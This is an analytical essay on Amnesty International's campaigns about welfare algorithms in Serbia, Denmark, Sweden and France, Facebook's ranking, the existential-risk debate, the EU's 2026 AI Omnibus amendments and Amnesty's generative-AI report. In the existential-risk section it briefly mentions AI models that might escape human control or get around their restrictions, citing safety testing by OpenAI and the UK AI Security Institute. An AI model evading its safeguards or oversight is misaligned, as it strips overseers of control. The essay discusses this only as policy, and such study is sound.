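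Amnesty chose interviewees who had lost support, so their cases can't show how common wrongful removals are. The national figures don't settle the question either. The number of recipients fell by 35,000 between March 2022 and August 2023, to 176,000. Context's *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out* reports A 11's estimate that up to 27,000 people had been removed since the law took effect. But the total had already dropped from 268,000 in 2018 to around 210,000 in 2020, before the registry existed, and then seems to have stayed level until the law came in. This timing suggests the law may have contributed to the later fall, but the figures come from different sources and other things may have changed too.

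Serbia's labour ministry denied that the registry involved any automation and said that social workers had full autonomy. It also said that in 106,838 cases in the first year, people learned that they could claim additional support. That is a real benefit, and the figure is larger than any estimate of the harm. But the ministry did not say how many people were flagged as ineligible and then removed, so outsiders cannot compare the benefit with the harm.

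### How a risk score singles people out

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 single parents and 9,000 other claimants, and has overpaid 4% of each group. Its inspectors checked 20% of the single parents but only 5% of the others, so they found 8 overpaid single parents and 18 other overpaid claimants. A model trained on these results, with every unchecked claim marked as correct, would estimate that the agency had overpaid 0.8% of single parents and 0.2% of the others. It would rate single parents as four times as risky, although both groups were overpaid at the same rate. The agency would then inspect single parents even more heavily in the next round.

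The agency could avoid this mistake by training the model on a random sample of claims. But single parents might still get higher scores, because their benefits have more conditions to get wrong (a new partner moving in, for instance). The same is true of a disability benefit that depends on both health and earnings. The scores would be accurate, but honest single parents would still face more investigations than honest couples. Most single parents are women, and under EU equality law a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. So an agency can't defend a score merely by showing that it predicts well.

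Denmark's welfare authority, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), had up to 60 models in 2019. One, called "Really Single", is meant to detect people who claim a single person's supplement while living with a partner. It repeatedly splits claimants into smaller groups by features such as income, length of residence and the size of their home. A claimant with unusual features ends up alone in a group after only a few splits, and UDK treats that as a reason to investigate. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) argues that this puts migrants, disabled people and others with less typical households at risk. Another model, "Model Abroad", estimates the strength of a person's ties to other countries, partly from their citizenship, and UDK gives priority to investigating people with stronger ties outside the European Economic Area.

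Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the Danish newspaper Politiken investigated UDK before Amnesty did, and Lighthouse shared its documents with Amnesty. Amnesty then spent two years on interviews, focus groups and information requests, as GIJN's *How We Did It* recounts. UDK released redacted documents on four models but refused a joint audit, saying the data were sensitive and details would help fraudsters. It also said it held no demographic data on the people its models flagged and overwrote the list of high-risk cases.

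The researchers could therefore see some of the models' inputs but not whom the models flagged. This is enough to object to the use of citizenship, which explicitly treats people differently. For "Really Single", it shows a risk of discrimination but not discrimination itself, and the report sometimes fails to distinguish the two. An agency that keeps no record of whom it flags can't show that its system is fair either.

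UDK did release one useful figure, that 54% of the cases its control unit opened in 2023 with the help of "Really Single" turned out to be legitimate. Amnesty International responded that UDK must make sure such false positives "do not occur", which no screening method can do. The other 46% of cases had something wrong with them, a fairly good rate for the agency. How an investigation treats people in the legitimate cases matters more. One person told Amnesty that living with the threat of investigation was like "sitting at the end of the gun". UDK replied that a caseworker reviews every case before any action. It denied that its models have discrimination built in and rejected Amnesty's argument that they fall under the AI Act's ban on social scoring.

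In Sweden, too, Amnesty's criticism followed an investigation by journalists. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed the outcomes of the Social Insurance Agency's fraud checks. They found that the agency's system disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. Amnesty called for the agency to stop using the system. The agency said it complied with Swedish law.

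The French case had stronger evidence about the model, because the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net had obtained source code for earlier versions. The family benefits agency gives each recipient a score between zero and one, and being poor, unemployed, or disabled and in work could raise it. In October 2024, Amnesty and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. The agency has presented the score as a way to find payment errors rather than fraud.

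Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested one of its models, which screens requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Its analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained and the Guardian reported in December 2024, found statistically significant disparities in whom the model selected. The department said this raised no immediate concern about discrimination, because staff make the final decision. Amnesty's own UK report, *Too Much Technology, Not Enough Empathy* (2025), focused mostly on barriers to claiming benefits. Drawing on claimants' accounts, it described people who struggled to claim because they had no reliable internet access or because a disability made the online forms hard to use.

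### AI as "double speak for austerity"

Banerji's colleagues usually presented the Lab's findings in public. Nolan presented those on India, Satija those on Serbia (reported by RFE/RL), and Hellen Mukiri-Smith those on Denmark (in Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground*, 2024). Banerji and Satija drew the cases together in an essay on 7 February 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris.

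Banerji and Satija (2025), in *AI as Double Speak for Austerity*, argue that governments describe AI in public services as efficient while making "crushing budget cuts" to housing, education and healthcare. Technology companies gain power, they argue, by selling efficiency to officials who already want it. When the systems fail, they harm poor and marginalised people, as in Serbia, Denmark, Sweden and France. Banerji and Satija conclude that governments should immediately roll back any system already found to create exclusion and inequality.

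The link with austerity is the weakest step in the argument. The essay gives no figures for any cut. One of its two opening examples, the $500 billion Stargate project in the United States, is a plan by private companies to build data centres and has little to do with welfare. Denmark is an odd example of austerity because it spends 26% of its GDP on welfare. Serbia fits better, since its spending on tax-funded benefits fell from 3.1% of GDP in 2019 to 2.7% in 2021, but that cut came before Serbia introduced the Social Card. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that automation makes it easier to enforce a policy of spending less on poor people.

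The point about corporate power holds up better, though not for the reason in the essay. Banerji and Satija cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model undercut American claims about how much computing AI needs, but none of the welfare systems in the essay depends on that kind of model. Telangana is better evidence, because the state kept the code secret, citing a company's rights over the software. In Denmark, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality when Amnesty asked about its agreement with UDK.

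The algorithm causes more of the harm in some cases than in others. In Bee's case, the software made the first mistake and officials made the second. Dinko's family lost their support because of an old vehicle record, which a social worker with time and discretion might have ignored. Other Serbians lost theirs because they earned slightly more from collecting scrap than the income limit of 11,445 dinars a month, which was below the absolute poverty line of 12,500. A perfect registry would have removed them too. Withdrawing the software would help Bee's and Dinko's families, but only a change in the law would help the scrap collectors.

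The essay also objects to "allowing machines to make decisions" about who can afford food. In Serbia, Denmark and Telangana, a person formally makes the decision. That safeguard failed in Serbia and Telangana, where staff deferred to the software even when claimants brought evidence against its findings. Amnesty has less evidence that this happens in Denmark.

Automation has a stronger defence than the essay allows. Jayesh Ranjan, Telangana's top IT official, said that the old system of home visits depended on officials' discretion, which was "opaque and misused and led to corruption". His claim is self-serving but has some basis, because Indian governments had found corrupt officials diverting subsidies to people who weren't eligible. In Serbia, applicants used to go from office to office collecting paper documents, and the registry shortened that process for many. UDK also gets cases from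 tip-offs by neighbours, who may be more biased than a model and are harder to audit. A fair test would compare the errors, delays and costs of each system with those of the one it replaced, but none of these governments has published one.

Amnesty's own reports were more cautious about withdrawal. Its key recommendations for Serbia in 2023 were higher payments, looser eligibility rules and independent monitoring of the registry, whereas A 11 Initiative wanted the law abolished. For Denmark, Amnesty asked for a pause until UDK could show that its models were lawful. In the Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India*, the journalist Karen Rebelo prefers redesign, with proper pilots, independent audits, published error rates and a way to claim benefits without the technology.

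Telangana and Serbia would have prevented much of the harm by continuing to pay claimants until a person had checked the evidence and the claimants had had a chance to answer. This would cost money, because some ineligible people would be paid for longer. But the state can bear a few months of overpayment more easily than Mirjana could go a few months without income. The case for withdrawing a system is stronger where its design is the problem, as with a fraud score that uses citizenship. According to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, Telangana has neither adopted this safeguard nor withdrawn its system.

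### Ranking on social media

Amnesty has also investigated Facebook's ranking algorithms. They favour posts that people are likely to react to, so a post that makes readers angry can spread further than a dull one. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty concluded that these algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, before the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh in 2017. Its evidence included internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. A 2023 report reached a similar conclusion about Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. It covered the case of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in November 2021 after Facebook posts had named and accused him.

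Meta, Facebook's owner, acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It later turned down a request from Rohingya refugees to fund education in the camps. Myanmar's army planned and carried out its own campaign, and nobody can calculate how much less violence there would have been with a different news feed. Amnesty claims that Meta contributed to the harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that has contributed to a violation should help to remedy it, even if someone else was mainly responsible.

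## AI summits, existential risk and changes to the AI Act, 2025 and 2026

Since 2023 Amnesty has complained that lawmakers give too much attention to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some researchers and technology executives worry more about this risk than about the harm that welfare algorithms and news feeds have already done to people.

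In September 2023, before the final talks on the AI Act, Mher Hakobyan asked lawmakers in an Amnesty International statement to deal with existing problems, such as discriminatory decisions that cut people off from basic rights, "instead of focusing disproportionally on the 'existential threats' posed by AI". He objected to how much attention these threats received, but did not say they were imaginary.

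In March 2025, Amnesty's senior director of research and policy wrote in The Wire that "existential doomsday narratives", pushed mainly by industry, had dominated the AI summits in the United Kingdom (2023) and South Korea (2024). The article, *Paris Summit Showed That Policy Makers Ignore How AI is Harming People*, describes these narratives as one of the stories that technology bosses tell to deflect regulation based on human rights.

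By the director's own account, though, President Macron used the Paris summit of February 2025 to promote France as a place to invest, and the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, called for deregulation. Officials also talked about AI "sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to build and run its own AI. In a statement for Amnesty International before the summit, Damini Satija rejected the idea that governments must choose between innovation and regulation, and complained that the organisers had not helped activists who needed visas. In Amnesty International's response to the New Delhi summit of 16 to 20 February 2026, Erika Guevara Rosas criticised the summit's emphasis on sovereignty and innovation, and said such meetings had proved largely irrelevant to binding protections. Neither Satija nor Guevara Rosas mentioned existential risk in these statements.

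The essay that Banerji and Satija published just before the Paris summit doesn't either, though it does express a general distrust of AI companies' predictions. They took DeepSeek's success as a sign that business interests, rather than science, lay behind the industry's claims. But they don't extend that distrust to companies' warnings of catastrophe, so the essay is not evidence that Banerji shares Hakobyan's view.

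### Whether one worry crowds out another

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

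*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this result as a refutation of the distraction claim. That goes too far, because the experiments measured what the public felt after reading headlines, and Hakobyan was talking about lawmakers. A minister who cares about both kinds of risk may still have the budget for only one new inspectorate. Testing his version of the claim would require comparing how parliaments and regulators spent their time and money before and after talk of extinction became common.

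Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained pressure for regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms. The harms that concern Amnesty are somewhat different, and most people probably find it harder to imagine losing a food card because software confused two men called Ali than losing a job to AI.

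The AI Act's history doesn't fit the distraction claim very well either. Negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, a month after the British summit. They added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, and kept the high-risk duties for welfare and policing. Amnesty lost its fight for a full ban on facial recognition, but it blamed pressure from member states.

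Amnesty's charge that industry drives the talk of existential risk does not show that the risk is unfounded, because a company can have a selfish reason for giving a correct warning. Companies are also not alone in taking the risk seriously. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), lists "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for abilities that could help them escape human control.

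None of this shows that AI will cause extinction. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in making its models sound powerful, but the Institute doesn't sell models. Even if the director's description of the earlier summits is fair, it is not a good reason to set the subject aside.

### The right to life

Human-rights law may already cover part of the risk. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life, and the UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must also protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies.

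A case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul shows how such a duty works. In 1991 an expert report warned the authorities that methane from the tip could explode. They did not act, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people living nearby. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004, in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, that the state had violated the right to life. The authorities had known of the danger and could have prevented the deaths, although nobody had intended them.

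This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because engineers understand methane, while experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control at all. The duty therefore applies most clearly where there is specific evidence, such as a model getting around its restrictions. A state that knew of such incidents but required no outside testing or incident reports would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable precautions. The duty would not require a state to ban advanced AI.

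The UN Guiding Principles support the same conclusion for companies. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) explains that, under the Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right. Extinction would be the worst possible case on all three. The Principles don't settle how much a company should spend on preventing a very severe harm that may be very unlikely, which is what people in the dispute mostly disagree about.

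The framing is also useful because governments have often cited extreme threats to justify extreme powers, as Amnesty found with spyware and terrorism. A measure against AI catastrophe, such as monitoring who uses powerful computers, would have to pass the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

In the Paris statement, Satija said that human-rights standards should apply during research, development and testing, and listed lethal autonomous weapons among the technologies incompatible with human rights. In May 2026 Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about military uses of generative AI. OpenAI replied, but Anthropic had not when Amnesty published OpenAI's reply. Yet the chapter on legal standards in *Violations in the Shell* has sections on privacy, equality, expression and thought, but none on the right to life.

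### The case for the AI Omnibus

By late 2025, lawmakers were more obviously preoccupied with economic competition than with the risk of human extinction. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act before most of its duties had taken effect. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the AI Omnibus, was part of a wider package that also covered data protection.

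It mainly concerned high-risk systems, which the Act allows only if certain duties are met. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* lists these duties as risk management, documentation, human oversight, transparency, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. For uses listed in Annex III, such as welfare, policing and hiring, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under Annex I, the Act also covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The deadline for these was August 2027.

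The Commission's practical argument was that the Act required companies to build accurate, well-documented systems, but the technical standards explaining how to do so were late. Many countries had also not set up the necessary authorities. The final text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) repeats these points and adds that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. It also cites competitiveness and innovation as reasons to help companies that must follow several sets of rules at once. Existential risk is not among the reasons for the delay.

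Satija replied for Amnesty International that the EU was giving in to companies' profit motives and should enforce its laws properly instead of dismantling them. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* adds two objections: that companies would no longer have to register a decision to exempt themselves from the high-risk rules, and that a later deadline would let more systems qualify for a "grandfathering" clause, which spares systems already on the market from many duties.

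Campaigners also objected to the process. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission held "reality check" meetings mainly with the private sector. In EDRi's joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026), Amnesty and eight other organisations argued that delays in standards called for guidance and resources rather than a weaker law.

The Commission's argument about standards was reasonable, since a small company can't easily prove compliance without knowing what counts as proof. But its original proposal fit that argument better than the final law does. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states made 2 December 2027 the fixed start date instead.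 This gave companies certainty, but the duties will now wait until that date even if the standards are ready earlier.

### What the deal changed

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, although Amnesty and its partners had asked members to reject it. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments became law on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

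| Rule | Old date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems sold before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
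| Ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay for Annex III is 16 months (EDRi and ECNL both give 15), but it can be much longer in practice. Under the old timetable, a benefits agency that started using a new high-risk system in October 2026 would have had to comply from the first day. The system now counts as an older one, so the agency has until August 2030 unless the design changes significantly after December 2027. A private company that started selling hiring software in October 2026 has no final deadline unless it makes such a change. The delay changes little for Denmark's existing welfare models, which already had until 2030 if they count as high-risk under the Act.

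The timetable gives some support to Amnesty's complaint about priorities. The EU left the rules for general-purpose models in place, including the duties meant to prevent large-scale harm, but postponed the rules for AI in welfare and policing. It more likely did so because developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow than because it considered those rules more important. Either way, people facing automated benefits decisions have to wait longer for protection.

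Campaigners stopped the Commission from deleting the registration rule. A company that decides its system isn't high-risk, even though the system is used in a high-risk area, must still enter it in a public database, but no longer has to publish its reasons or name the countries where the system is available. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

Other safeguards became weaker. Providers and users of AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. ECNL warns that poorly trained staff will be less able to challenge a system's decisions, a problem Amnesty had already described in Serbia. AI in machinery will mostly follow separate machinery rules, a change the joint paper blames on pressure from industry and the German government. Companies with up to 749 employees may qualify for simpler procedures.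 The law still requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, a requirement that parts of industry had wanted to remove.

The joint paper also criticises a wider permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. But Amnesty's own research in Denmark suggests that such a permission could be useful, because Amnesty could not establish whether the welfare models discriminated, partly because demographic data was missing. The new rule would let a welfare agency check for discrimination, under strict conditions and only where other data would not be enough. A better objection is that the rule does not require anyone to check.

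The new bans cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. A company breaks them if it sells a system for that purpose, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and has no reasonable safeguards. Amnesty and its partners called the harms severe but feared that a broad ban would lead companies to remove lawful sexual content. They also complained that lawmakers had rushed the bans through while still letting police use emotion recognition and letting companies export systems that are prohibited in the EU. The EU's choices are inconsistent, but that is a poor reason to delay helping victims of fake sexual images.

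### The report on generative AI

Later in May 2026, Amnesty published a report applying its human-rights tests to chatbots and image generators. The report is titled *Violations in the Shell* on the Dutch section's website and *Unlawful by design* on Amnesty International's website. Its opening pages credit Amnesty as an organisation and do not name Banerji or the Lab. Banerji was the report's spokesperson in the press release, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026), which identifies her as head of the Lab. "These choices are not inevitable," she said of companies' decision to train models on personal data taken without consent.

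The researchers compared the published specifications of tools including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek with human-rights law, but did not test any models. They drew on academic studies, journalism, company documents and Amnesty's earlier work. They also wrote to ten companies and received replies from Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, OpenAI and Meta.

The report's main finding is that web scraping, the automated copying of text and images from websites, is a mass invasion of privacy when it collects data from billions of posts and images, whatever the finished model does. A photograph someone posted for friends can become training data without their knowledge. The report cites UN guidance that information keeps some protection even after its owner shares it publicly. Amnesty asks states to ban standalone generative AI systems built in this way.

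The report also finds that models reproduce racist and sexist patterns in their training data and work best in English. When they moderate social media, they may mistranslate posts in other languages and wrongly remove them, though the report's summary supports this point with a 2019 publication, which predates ChatGPT. People may also trust a chatbot so much that it shapes their beliefs, which Amnesty treats as a risk to freedom of thought.

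The press release cites a 48% rise in Google's greenhouse gas emissions since 2019 and a 29% rise in Microsoft's between 2020 and 2024. Each figure covers the whole company, so neither measures how much generative AI added.

The privacy argument is strongest on consent, since few people who posted a family photograph ten years ago could have expected this use of it. It is weaker on necessity. Amnesty says small language models are a less intrusive option, and describes them as more accurate and often trained on local or specialised data. That may be true for a narrow task, but a small model can't replace a general chatbot for most purposes. Many small models are also trained on scraped text, or on the output of larger models that were. If no alternative does the same job, Amnesty has to argue that the intrusion is disproportionate despite the benefits, which the report's summary covers only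 briefly.

The proposed ban covers standalone products such as chatbots, but not generative features in larger products such as word processors. The same model, trained on the same photographs, would therefore be illegal as a chatbot but legal as part of a word processor. If the violation happens when a company collects the data, how it later packages the model shouldn't matter.

European law may soon move away from Amnesty's position. In May 2026 the EU was still negotiating the data-protection half of the Commission's package. ECNL says this half would let companies cite their own "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data they had already collected, without asking for consent, and could lead to mass scraping.
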